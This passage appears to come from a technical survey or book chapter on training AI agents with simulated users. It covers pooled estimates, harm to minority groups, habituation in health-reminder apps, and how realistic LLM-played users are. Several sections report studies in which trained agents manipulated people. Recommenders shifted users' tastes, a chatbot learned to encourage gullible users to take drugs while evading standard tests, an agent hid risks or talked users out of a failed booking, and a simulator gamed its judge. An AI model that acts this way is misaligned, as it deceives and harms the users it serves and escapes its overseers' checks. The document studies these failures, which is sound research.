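Once the app is running, real responses can correct the agent's beliefs about each user, but they arrive slowly. *Pooling* data from similar people can speed up the correction. In a simple version, the app estimates how a user responds by taking a weighted average of her own record and the group's. After n observations of her, her own record gets a weight of n/(n + k), where k is the variance of the noise in one observation divided by the variance between people. The app therefore relies more on the group when observations are noisy or people are alike.

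Suppose, with invented numbers, that people go for a walk after 40% of reminders on average, and that individual rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Then k is about 24, and after six reminders a user's own record gets a weight of 20%. With so little data, an estimate from a typical user's own record alone would be off by about 20 percentage points, and the pooled estimate by about 9.

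Pooling makes the app treat a user who walks after only 10% of reminders as more like other people than she is. After six reminders, her pooled estimate is 34% on average, which is 24 points too high. An estimate from her own record alone would typically be off by half as much, 12 points. The pooled estimate is still 25% on average after 24 reminders and 16% after 96, which takes 32 weeks at three reminders a week.

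Pooling data only among people who behave alike can reduce this pull towards the majority. But the app must then identify a user's group from their first few responses, and an unusual group may have too few members to provide much data.

### One policy, unequal effects

Gao, Yang and Chi (2024), in *Get a Head Start*, tested policies for different groups in a probability course at North Carolina State University. Their tutoring program decides whether a student should solve the next problem alone, study a worked solution, or solve it together with the tutor. They divided 1,148 past students into four groups by how they behaved at the start of the program, then used the past records to choose one of four policies for each group. Three came from reinforcement learning, and teaching experts designed the fourth.

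The next semester, 140 students completed the study, each randomly assigned one of the four policies, so Gao and colleagues could compare students from the same group who had received different policies. The table shows the average learning gain, the improvement from the first exam to the last, adjusted for the first exam score.

| Group | Students in the test semester | Gain with the policy chosen for everyone | Gain with the policy chosen for the group |
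|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group | 92 | 14 | 14 (same policy) |
| Second-largest group | 30 | 18 | 18 (same policy) |
| Students who worked quickly and carelessly | 12 | −12 | 24 |
| Students who overused hints and made many mistakes | 6 | −20 | 32 |

Standard methods selected the policy in the third column by estimating the average result for all students. If it affected every student in a group equally, giving it to all 140 would produce an average gain of 11, but students in the two small groups would do worse on the last exam than on the first. Past students in those groups had average gains of −1 and −2, so the policy seems to have done more harm than the teaching it replaced. Choosing a policy for each group would raise the overall average to about 16.

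These results are uncertain because the four figures for the two small groups come from only 13 students, and each average covers just two to four of them. The policies also came from records of real students, not from a simulator. But the same harm could occur with simulated users, because an agent trained to maximise an average can gain more from a small improvement for the majority than it loses by harming a few.

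Agents that steer people's choices may also affect some people more than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) reanalysed steering experiments that included a game with two options. They fitted very small neural networks to people's choices to examine the preferences those choices settled towards. They classed 36% of participants as resistant to the agent, and these people had been close to indifferent between the options beforehand. Across participants, earlier behaviour predicted susceptibility with a correlation of −0.60. If the finding holds up, developers could identify vulnerable users before an agent starts to influence them.

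The published abstract doesn't define resistance or explain how George and colleagues measured susceptibility. The correlation could be partly an artefact. If susceptibility means the change from a person's initial preference, anyone whose initial measurement happens to be too low will seem to have changed more. Even if the measurements before and after were unrelated but equally variable, the change would correlate with the initial value at −0.71, with a slope of −1. The reported correlation of −0.60 and slope of −0.86 are not far from those values. A better test would be to predict the susceptibility of new people in advance and compare them with similar people who never interacted with the agent.

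### Reporting more than the average

A developer can report the result for the worst-served group next to the average. In the reminder example, sending everyone 3 reminders helps 50% of users on average and 0% of those who want 14. The worst-group result is also 0% for every other single schedule, which shows that the app has to adapt. The live result for *Sim2Rec* is an average, so it doesn't show whether some drivers did worse under the adaptive policy.

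In simulation, the developer can report results for the worst-served individual. Each simulated user can face the same policy thousands of times, which removes most of the noise from that user's results. The developer should include unusual users on purpose, because a random sample may contain very few of them.

With real people, the worst individual result is often bad luck. Suppose 100 users each receive ten reminders and have a 40% chance of walking after each one. About five will walk after at most one of the ten, even though the app serves everyone equally well. The developer should check whether the same people do badly in a second period before concluding that the policy doesn't suit them.

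Results for groups are more reliable, especially if the developer defines the groups before looking at the outcomes. With enough ways to divide the users, some group will do badly by chance. Useful divisions include how active people were before they installed the app and how they responded in the first week. The report should give the number of people in each group and the uncertainty of each result, because harm to a small group may not show clearly in the data.

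A poor result also doesn't prove that the agent caused harm. People who rarely exercise may still exercise more with the app than they would without it. To find out, the developer needs to withhold the agent from some randomly chosen members of each group. This can reveal harm to a group, but not to a particular person, because nobody can observe the same person's week both with and without the agent.

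The results must also include people who stop using the app. Suppose 100 people each run once a week before they install it. The reminders lead half of them to run twice a week, and annoy the other half so much that they delete the app and stop running. Running has doubled among the remaining users, but the average across all 100 people is still one run a week.

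## People who are changed by the agent

In that example, the reminders made some people stop running. An agent that deals with the same person for months can change her. She may stop noticing its messages, become annoyed, learn something or start to want different things. *Influence* means a lasting change of this kind that the agent's actions cause.

### Influence as a hidden state

A simulator can represent influence by giving each simulated user a hidden state, h, such as how strongly she still responds to reminders. The agent can't observe h directly, but h affects how she responds to an action a. The simulator contains influence if the probability of the next hidden state, P(h′ | h, a), depends on a. Otherwise, the agent's actions have no lasting effect on the simulated user. In the running simulator, a reminder acts directly on only one hidden state, memory, and can only raise it.

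*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines influence formally. It gives each person a hidden state, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. A policy influences her if the sequences of hidden states she may go through have different probabilities than they would under a policy that always does nothing. A training objective creates an *incentive* for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences her.

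An agent can influence people without an incentive to. An app trained on simulated users who never get annoyed will still annoy real ones. The definition also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, so a tutor that teaches a child arithmetic counts as influencing her.

### Fourteen reminders or eight

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reminder adds 0.10 runs and causes annoyance worth 0.03 runs. If reminders have no other effect, each has a net value of 0.07 runs, and the agent learns to send all 14 that the weekly cap allows. The simulator predicts a net gain of 0.98 runs a week.

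Suppose that each reminder also multiplies the effect of all later ones by 0.85, because people get used to them. The first reminder adds 0.10 runs, the second 0.085 and the third 0.072. The eighth adds 0.032, slightly more than the penalty for sending it, and the ninth adds 0.027, which is less than the penalty.

| Reminders in the week | Net gain in the simulator | Net gain with habituation |
|---|---|---|
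| 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 14 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

The sim-to-real gap is 0.80 runs. The shortfall is only 0.07, but that is more than a quarter of what the best policy would achieve.

In this example, the agent could reach the best policy by tracking the effect of its reminders and stopping when the next one would take away more than it adds. That works because all the reminders are equally well timed. Suppose instead that the agent could send a reminder now, at a poor moment, and that three good moments will follow. The reminder would add 0.04 runs, for an immediate net gain of 0.01. But it would also take away 15% of the 0.257 runs that the three later reminders would have added between them, a loss of 0.039. The agent should wait, and it can learn this only if the simulator includes the delayed loss.

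*The Potential Impact of Intelligent Systems for Mobile Health Self-Management Support* (Piette, Farris and colleagues, 2014) simulated text messages that encourage patients to take their medicine. When simulated patients tired of frequent messages, an agent that could choose to send nothing raised the share who took their medicine each day from 57% to 70%. Plain reminders, random messages and messages tailored to each patient's initial answers all left it at 56% or 57%. A simple rule of sending fewer messages would have been a tougher comparison.

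### How quickly real people habituate

The factor of 0.85 is invented, and developers have little evidence of what the real value is. The best evidence comes from trials that send messages at random, such as the Drink Less trial in *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*. At 8 pm every day for 30 days, the app decided at random whether to notify each of 349 people. They opened it within the hour on 12% to 13% of evenings with a notification and 4% of evenings without one. Over the next 24 hours, the figures were about 35% and 28%, so some notifications only brought forward a visit that would have happened anyway.

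The estimated effect, measured as a ratio, shrank by 0.7% a day, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.5% fall to a 1.2% rise. Over the month, this range runs from a halving of the effect to an increase of about two fifths. It excludes the fall of about 9% a day that the researchers had assumed when planning the trial, so people evidently didn't habituate that fast when they received at most one notification a day.

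Randomising each evening can reveal habituation because chance also determines how many notifications a person has received recently. But it can't show whether notifications eventually drive people away, because everyone receives about the same number over the month. To study that, the trial also assigned some people to no notifications and others to one every morning. Half of those without notifications had stopped using the app by day 7, compared with day 11 for those who received them. The difference was not significant, and the trial had enrolled less than a third of the 2,000 people it needed. The trial found no sign that notifications drove people away, but it can't rule this out.

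Ordinary logs mix the effects of reminders with the app's reasons for sending them, so a model fitted to them may include fatigue that doesn't exist or miss fatigue that does. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (Yao, Halpern and colleagues, 2020) describes the same difficulty with a system that recommends food. It is hard to tell from the system's records whether it causes unhealthy eating or reflects what people already like, because nobody observes their preferences directly. The paper proposes testing the system with artificial users whose habits are known, such as one who always accepts the first suggestion. These tests show what such a user would end up eating, but not how real people would change.

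### HeartSteps

The most developed example of an agent that accounts for delayed effects is in HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks. In its first trial, 37 inactive adults had a 30% chance of receiving a suggestion at each of five times a day for 42 days. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) reports that suggestions had less effect as the study went on. When people had recently received many suggestions, they tended to respond less to the next one and to be less active later.

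Liao and colleagues summarise recent prompting in one number, the *dosage*. At each decision time, the app multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if it has sent a suggestion since the last decision. If the app sent a suggestion at every opportunity, the dosage would approach 20. Over a week without suggestions, the dosage would fall by 83%.

The agent then estimates the delayed cost of a suggestion at dosage x as

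γ × (H(x, nothing) − H(x, suggestion))

H is the total reward the agent expects after the current reward, and γ is the discount factor. The agent is likely to send a suggestion when the immediate benefit probably exceeds this loss of future reward. It keeps the probability of sending between 10% and 80% so that it continues to collect evidence about both choices.

In simulations based on the first trial, this agent earned more reward for 29 of the 37 people than an agent that maximised immediate reward. However, the simulator used the same dosage variable as the agent, so the result can't show whether dosage describes real habituation. The agent also had the advantage of estimating a suggestion's benefit in a way that is less sensitive to errors about how much people walk without one.

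Early data from eight people in the second trial showed that the correction was too slow. One participant started to respond less around 10 July 2019, but the agent didn't start sending fewer suggestions until about 16 July. For another, the estimated benefit of a suggestion fell below zero, yet the chance of receiving one stayed between 20% and 40%. The trial went on to include 91 people, according to *Did we personalize?* (2023). Under the trial's protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the agent reviews each person's responses every night and sends fewer suggestions if they weaken.

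Random timing also leaves the developer with almost no data on high dosages. With a constant 30% chance of a suggestion, the dosage in the first trial would settle around 6 at most and rarely exceed 9, but an agent that sent a suggestion four times out of five would push it to about 16. A trial can cover that range by also randomising how often people receive suggestions, for example by sending many in some weeks and few in others.

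Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, consider such randomised trials the ideal source of data for a simulator. They recommend first drawing a diagram of what affects what, including effects that carry over from one day or week to the next. The developer then builds several versions of the simulator in which uncertain effects are stronger or weaker, to check that the chosen agent does well in all of them. Gazi, Gao and colleagues also recommend keeping the data from people who stopped using the app.

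### When the agent gains by changing people

Habituation lowers the agent's reward, so an agent that accounts for it has a reason to avoid it. Other changes in a user can raise the reward. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a simulation. The simulated users started with similar tastes, which drifted towards whatever the users expected to be shown. Users with certain tastes made more predictable choices, so the system could get more engagement from them.

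The table shows the total engagement each policy produced and what the same recommendations would have been worth to users with two other sets of tastes.

| Policy | With the users' current tastes | With their original tastes | With the tastes they would have had under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
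| Long-term, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term policy earned the most engagement by moving users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. The same recommendations would have been worth nothing to users with their original tastes. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which changing users' tastes increases engagement, so the simulation shows that an agent can learn to change tastes, but not how often real systems do.

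They also trained policies on a user model fitted to recorded choices, as a developer would have to. For the long-term policy trained this way without the penalty, the fitted model estimated the value in the last column at 1.48, but the true value was −1.83. The model missed much of the harm, though it still ranked the penalised policy higher.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win the approval of simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Some users, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, approved when it encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. On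 standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored about the same as before training.

The therapy conversations lasted a single turn, so the chatbot earned its reward by finding people who were already vulnerable rather than making them so. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the agent learned to change what they did by leaving out the risks. It learned this because simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting was unrealistic, and they tested none of the agents on real users.

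More recent evidence suggests that real people's approval can also reward unwelcome behaviour. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that fine-tuning language models to people's preferences made the models more likely to flatter users and seek a relationship with them, and that people's judgements favoured both behaviours. This doesn't show that the models changed anyone, but a developer who used such judgements as the reward would be training an agent to do more of both.

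### Leave influence out or put it in?

These results leave the developer with an awkward choice, which follows from five premises.

1. The agent's actions change users in ways that matter later.
2. In pre-training, the agent learns only about effects that the simulator contains.
3. Training favours whatever raises the reward, including changes in the user.
4. The reward is an imperfect measure of what is good for the user.
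5. Some changes therefore raise the reward and harm the user.

The first two premises imply that an agent trained on simulated users it cannot change will ignore the lasting harm it does. The other three imply that an agent trained on simulated users it can change may learn to do harm on purpose.

The first premise matters little for an agent that meets each user once. The second premise offers no protection if the agent keeps learning after release, because the agent can then learn from real people what the simulator left out. Leaving influence out of the simulator may therefore only postpone the second danger.

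The reward determines how serious the fifth premise is. In the reminder example, the only lasting change makes reminders less effective, so the agent can't gain by causing it, and the developer should include it in the user model. The danger is much greater when the hidden state also determines how the user scores the agent, as with clicks and approval, because the agent can then raise its score by changing the user. For each hidden state, a developer can ask whether the agent would earn more by pushing it in a harmful direction.

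Nor is exploitation confined to simulations: in the investment game, the trained agent profited from real people's trust.

### Ways out

Making the agent look only a short way ahead can stop it from gaining by changing users, but it also makes the agent ignore later effects that matter. In an example by Carroll and colleagues (2024), a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points on the first step because Bob dislikes the content, but earns 100 on every later step because he now likes it. It loses over one step, breaks even over two and gains over three or more, so a short horizon protects Bob. However, a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. The reminder agent also needs a long horizon to take account of habituation.

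Another approach is to penalise the agent for moving people away from the course they would have taken without it. The penalty in the 2022 simulation did roughly this, and it reduced engagement by about 30%. It used random recommendations to represent having no recommender, though random content can change people too. A developer also has to predict the course people would have taken without the agent, so errors in the user model affect the penalty as well. A reminder app can measure that course directly by sending no reminders to some randomly chosen people, as the Drink Less trial did.

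Restricting the agent's actions works well if the harm depends on something the developer can count. In the habituation example, a cap of eight reminders would give the best result even if the simulator did not model habituation. But the right cap depends on how fast people habituate. With a factor of 0.70 instead of 0.85, it is best to send 4 reminders, and with 0.95, all 14 are worth sending.

Restricting what a conversational agent says is much harder. Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a booking task where the booking tool failed, this stopped the agent from claiming to have made the booking. Instead, the agent learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety training data didn't help much either, even when it made up three quarters of the total.

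The developer could also reward the agent for what people think after they have had time to reflect. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a version of this as a constraint that limits how strongly a person, looking back with her final preferences, would wish things had gone differently. The constraint catches actions that please people now but that they later regret. However, an agent that can change a person's final preferences can also change how she judges the outcome. Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine a woman who asks her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than holding her to her plan, and she ends up content. Kanwal and Tran therefore want separate limits on manipulation, but they offer only a mathematical sketch and no experiment.

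Users' late judgements would be more trustworthy if the developer collected them after a period without the agent and compared them with those of people who never had it. This requires real people, because a simulated user's considered judgement is itself an output of the user model.

### When influence is the purpose

All these safeguards face the objection that some agents are meant to change people. A tutor fails if its students don't change, so a penalty for departing from how they would have developed without it would penalize every successful lesson. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health services deliberately shape what people want, and that many consider this legitimate.

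Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider a rule that allows such influence. A policy is acceptable if it is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every state of mind the person could end up in. A language course might pass, since people generally approve of it before and after learning the language. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist fails, because he objects beforehand. But the rule can be so strict that only doing nothing passes, and Kanwal and Tran expect this to happen often in practice. Carroll and colleagues compare this rule with seven other objectives and find that each of the eight either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious.

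Changing the story behind an example can make the agent's influence on a user seem welcome, even when the mathematics stays the same. So no formula applied to the simulator can settle which changes to users are acceptable. The developer has to decide which changes the agent may cause, and should tell users what those changes are.

Gazi and colleagues explain that the agent in the next version of HeartSteps will aim to make people feel more positive about physical activity, because such feelings seem to predict lasting habits better than short-term step counts do. Participants would probably welcome that change. The earlier trials never measured how people felt about activity, so the simulator infers it from how much they moved with and without a prompt. If that inference is wrong, the agent may learn to get people moving more without improving how they feel about it.

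## When a language model plays the user

The designers of the next HeartSteps have written down how they infer feelings from movement, so anyone who doubts the assumption can change it and train the agent again. A language model playing the user is in effect a cognitive model too, but nobody has written down its assumptions, so a developer can't change them in the same way. The developer's prompt may be only a few lines telling the model to reply to the assistant as a customer who wants to return some shoes. Everything else about the customer comes from the language model's training, including how much she reveals at once, how she reacts to a mistake and when she gives up.

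Companies train most language models to be helpful assistants, so a model playing the user will probably be clear, patient and cooperative too. Developers try to counteract this with prompts, often by instructing the model to avoid detail, make occasional mistakes and let the assistant ask for clarification. But the model may not behave as instructed, so to fill in an assumption table for this kind of user, the developer has to measure its behaviour and compare it with people's.

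### Customers who are too easy to serve

Zhou, Sun and colleagues made this comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), using τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customers' requests to an airline or a shop. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, then had 31 language models play the same customers, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The table shows how one of the 31 models differed from the people.

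| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues combine many such figures into an index from 0 to 100. If a behaviour has frequency M in simulation and H among people, its score is 100 × 2·min(M, H)/(M + H). GPT-4o therefore scores 6.7 for short messages. The index averages the scores for four groups of behaviours with two other scores, which measure how closely the agent's success rate with simulated customers matches its success rate with people, and how closely the simulated customers' ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The best simulated customer, played by DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. When the researchers compared separate groups of people with each other, the score was 92.7.

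The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models made the tasks easier than people did, partly by giving all the relevant details at the start. An agent trained on such customers gets little practice asking for missing information.

Simulated users also reveal too much at once in less formal tasks. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations about trips, recipes, gifts and learning a skill, held by 146 people, with 1,856 simulated ones on the same topics. People more often worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan straight away, except when choosing gifts.

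A language model can also supply the reward, by rating the agent as a user would. Zhou and colleagues had both GPT-5.1 and people rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall quality higher by 18%. Training on these ratings would reward an agent for sounding natural when people find it robotic. The benchmark's automatic reward, which checks whether the agent made the right changes to a database, also did not match people's judgements. People thought 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures were successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes were incomplete or unsuccessful.

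Better instructions may not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a more realistic persona for GPT-5-mini and tried it on 50 tasks. Some behaviours became more like people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The human participants were also playing a role, and people with their own money at stake may be less patient, so the gap between simulated and real customers could be larger than the study suggests.

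### An experiment in which only the simulated user varied

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how an unrealistic user affects an agent that trains on it, which these measurements don't show. They trained several copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, changing only the simulated user, which was always a version of a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B.

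| Simulated user | Opening message | Later messages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | Written by the model | The model follows an instruction to act as a typical user |
| Role-player with real openings | Written by a real person | The same instruction |
| Role-player with personas | Written by a real person | The instruction may add a trait, such as impatience, careless typing or a habit of asking side questions |
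| Fine-tuned user | Written by a real person | The model has had further training on real users' messages |

Suh and colleagues trained the fine-tuned user on about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's models. The model learned to predict what the person wrote next and when the person stopped. Binz and colleagues made Centaur in roughly the same way, using data from psychological experiments.

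In each practice conversation, the simulated user had a goal that another language model had summarised from a real conversation. The assistant had to work out the goal from the user's messages. After at most five exchanges, two language models that could see the goal scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was the assistant's reward. Each assistant trained on roughly 100,000 conversations.

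Suh and colleagues then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. For at least five turns, participants saw replies from two unnamed assistants and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply. In the table, a tie counts as half a win.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player's assistant against the untrained assistant | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
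| Fine-tuned user's assistant against the untrained assistant | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Fine-tuned user's assistant against the plain role-player's | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Training with the plain role-player raised the assistant's average score with that simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people showed no clear preference for the resulting assistant. They modestly preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. Many described it as personal and attentive to context, though some found its responses too long or too literary. People often found the assistant trained with the plain role-player thorough but stiff.

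The study with people can't show how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned user's conversations, unlike the plain role-player's, also began with real messages. Participants didn't try assistants trained with the other two role-players, so the only evidence separating these causes comes from an automatic test.

### Real openings, personas and larger models

That test was WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the final reply. Three language models not used in training checked each reply against a list of requirements written for that conversation.

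| Assistant trained with | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real openings | 59.9% |
| Role-player with personas | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned user | 68.4% |

Suh and colleagues conclude that more realistic simulated users produce better assistants, but most of the improvement came from the real opening messages. The assistant trained with personas beat the one trained with real openings alone 51.0% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.8 points, so the personas may have added nothing. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user, which also used real openings, beat the openings-only assistant 60.0% of the time, so fine-tuning evidently helped too.

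A more capable language model did not make a better role-player. Assistants trained with persona-based users played by the newer Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B beat the untrained assistant 60.0% and 63.3% of the time, about the same as before. Fine-tuned users did improve with size. Assistants trained with them beat the untrained assistant 67.9% of the time when the user model had 7 billion parameters, 68.4% when it had 14 billion and 75.0% when it had 32 billion. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model learns more from the records.

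### The same assistants with unfamiliar users

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulated users it had not trained with. The table gives some of the average helpfulness scores, out of 100, assigned by language models.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Plain role-player's assistant | Fine-tuned user's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
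| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Another fine-tuned user, from later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the plain role-player scores 88.5 with that user and 72.9 with the fine-tuned user. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user drops from 88.7 to 82.5 with the same change of user. Suh and colleagues warn that scores with different users are not directly comparable, because a cooperative user raises any assistant's score. Even the untrained assistant scores 7.6 points lower with the fine-tuned user. Comparing assistants with the same user is fair. The two trained assistants are 0.2 points apart with the role-player and 9.6 points apart with the fine-tuned user, so a developer who tested them only with the role-player would have concluded that they were equally good.

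Suh and colleagues also compared how the fine-tuned user's assistant and the one trained on real openings scored as conversations got longer. The difference in score stayed about the same when a role-player was the user, but widened with the fine-tuned user because the role-player's assistant handled later messages less well. Errors in a user model also compound over a conversation. People's preference for the fine-tuned user's assistant tended to grow as the conversation went on, although the estimates for single turns are imprecise.

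### How far the result carries

These assistants are much smaller than current commercial ones. An even smaller assistant, with 1.5 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on WildBench. But a frontier model may already handle vague or impatient users well and so benefit less.

Participants tried only writing tasks, which are among those where the choice of simulated user matters most. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user met 12.9 percentage points more of the creative writing requirements than the assistant trained with the plain role-player. The two did not differ significantly in mathematics and coding. The results with people may therefore overstate the benefit for an assistant that mostly helps programmers.

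The fine-tuned user imitates people who talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. People may ask today's assistants for different things and tolerate fewer mistakes. A simulated user built from later conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, produced the same ranking of assistants, which is reassuring, but those assistants are old now too. A similar mismatch arises during training, because an improving assistant writes replies unlike any in the recorded conversations. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a few turns, but the assistant would then have less chance to learn that a clarifying question can help later.

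A developer with real conversations may not need a simulated user. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant to write the next reply at each point in recorded conversations, with the same judges scoring the replies. On WildBench, this assistant beat all three trained with role-players and tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned user. WildBench favours this method because it also scores a single reply to a recorded conversation. In full conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the one trained on recorded conversations. On this evidence, recorded conversations are better training material than a role-player, and a fine-tuned user is slightly better still.

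Language models that play users may work better in other tasks. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), tests with people confirmed that the method in *UserRL* enabled a mid-sized open model to outperform commercial ones. The simulated users in *UserRL* covered tasks such as travel planning and using software tools. The agent also learned from worked examples before training with simulated users, so the result doesn't show how much the simulated users contributed.

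Fine-tuning on casual conversations is also insufficient for some tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested UserLM-8B, another model fine-tuned on WildChat, as a τ-bench customer. It scored 62.0 on their index, well below the best general-purpose models, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A τ-bench customer has to follow a detailed brief, which people chatting with an assistant rarely do. To train a service agent, a developer would need a user model fitted to conversations with that kind of service.

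### The range of real users

A simulator can produce a plausible user in every conversation and still represent only a few kinds of people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users. The researchers took 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and gave each simulator the real users' goals. A language model then described how each real or simulated user behaved, such as how they made requests and responded to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 groups and compared how real and simulated users were distributed among them.

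The measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the distributions are identical. Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 in coding and 0.020 in writing. The closest simulator in coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246. In writing, UserLM-8B came closest at 0.411, helped by training data that overlapped with the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was next at 0.466.

When Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated coding users, it left out terse users who gave orders and added unrealistic ones who offered many thanks, greetings and farewells. An agent trained with it would get little practice with users who type a few words and expect working code. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters came closer to real users than the one with 70 billion, so a larger model was not always better.

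Many of the simulators were much more like each other than like people. Nearly a third of the comparisons between simulators gave a divergence below 0.10, and models from the same family tended to be the most alike. Replacing one language model with another may therefore change the simulated users very little.

Mixing simulators that behave differently can bring simulated users closer to real ones. When Mehri and colleagues chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation, the divergence in coding fell from 0.246 to 0.226, about a tenth of the distance to real users. Mixing two similar simulators, Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5, did worse than using Gemma alone. The study did not train agents on these mixtures, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would matter to people.

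A simulator can also score well on one test of realism and poorly on another. The simulator HumanLM-opinion almost matched Gemini 3.1 Pro in coding, yet scored only 46.9 on Zhou and colleagues' index. Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of realism with the resulting assistants' performance on WildBench. Some measures, such as how closely message lengths matched people's, broadly agreed with that performance, but others, such as the use of capital letters, did not.

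One of the more informative measures was whether the simulated user ended the conversation when the real person did. Role-playing models almost never ended a conversation, while the fine-tuned model usually stopped at the right time. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), which compares simulated customers with real purchase outcomes, points out that a recent test of simulators examines how users communicate rather than what they decide. When an agent can drive people away, a user's decision to leave matters much more than their spelling or politeness.

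### Training a simulator to pass for a person

Fine-tuning teaches a simulator to reproduce the reply that a person gave, although the same person could have said many other things. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward a simulator for any reply that could pass as the person's own. During training, a language model sees some of the person's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one simulated. It gives a score s from 1, if the real reply seems much more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

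(min(s, 5) − 1)/6

Scores of 5, 6 and 7 earn the same reward, so the simulator gets no extra reward for seeming much more human than the person. In early experiments without this limit, the simulator learned to exploit the judge this way.

Wang and colleagues then asked 360 people to pick the real reply from similar pairs. The table shows how often they picked the simulated one. If people can't tell the two apart, they should pick the simulated reply half the time.

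| Training of the simulator | Chat with an assistant | Discussion on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Fine-tuning, then a reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning, then the reward for passing as the person | 57% | 50% |

Wang and colleagues treat the 57% as the best result in chat, but it may be a sign that the simulator exaggerates. The score is above 50% by more than the margin of error of about 5 points, so people seem to have found the simulated replies more convincing than the real ones. A simulator should match people, and by that standard fine-tuning alone and the reward for similar content both did better in chat. On Reddit, the new reward clearly beat fine-tuning alone but did about as well as the reward for similar content.

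Participants judged single replies, not whole conversations. Wang and colleagues did not train an assistant with any of these simulators and leave testing whether that would help to future work.

A simulated user can also provide the agent's reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulator assesses each of the assistant's replies from the user's point of view. Assistants trained on these assessments did better than those trained on an outside judge's scores, and took less compute to train. But if the simulated user is as generous as the ones Zhou and colleagues tested, the assistant will learn from inflated ratings. Before training on the assessments, a developer should compare them with those of people who had the same conversations.

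### Adding the behaviour that makes users difficult

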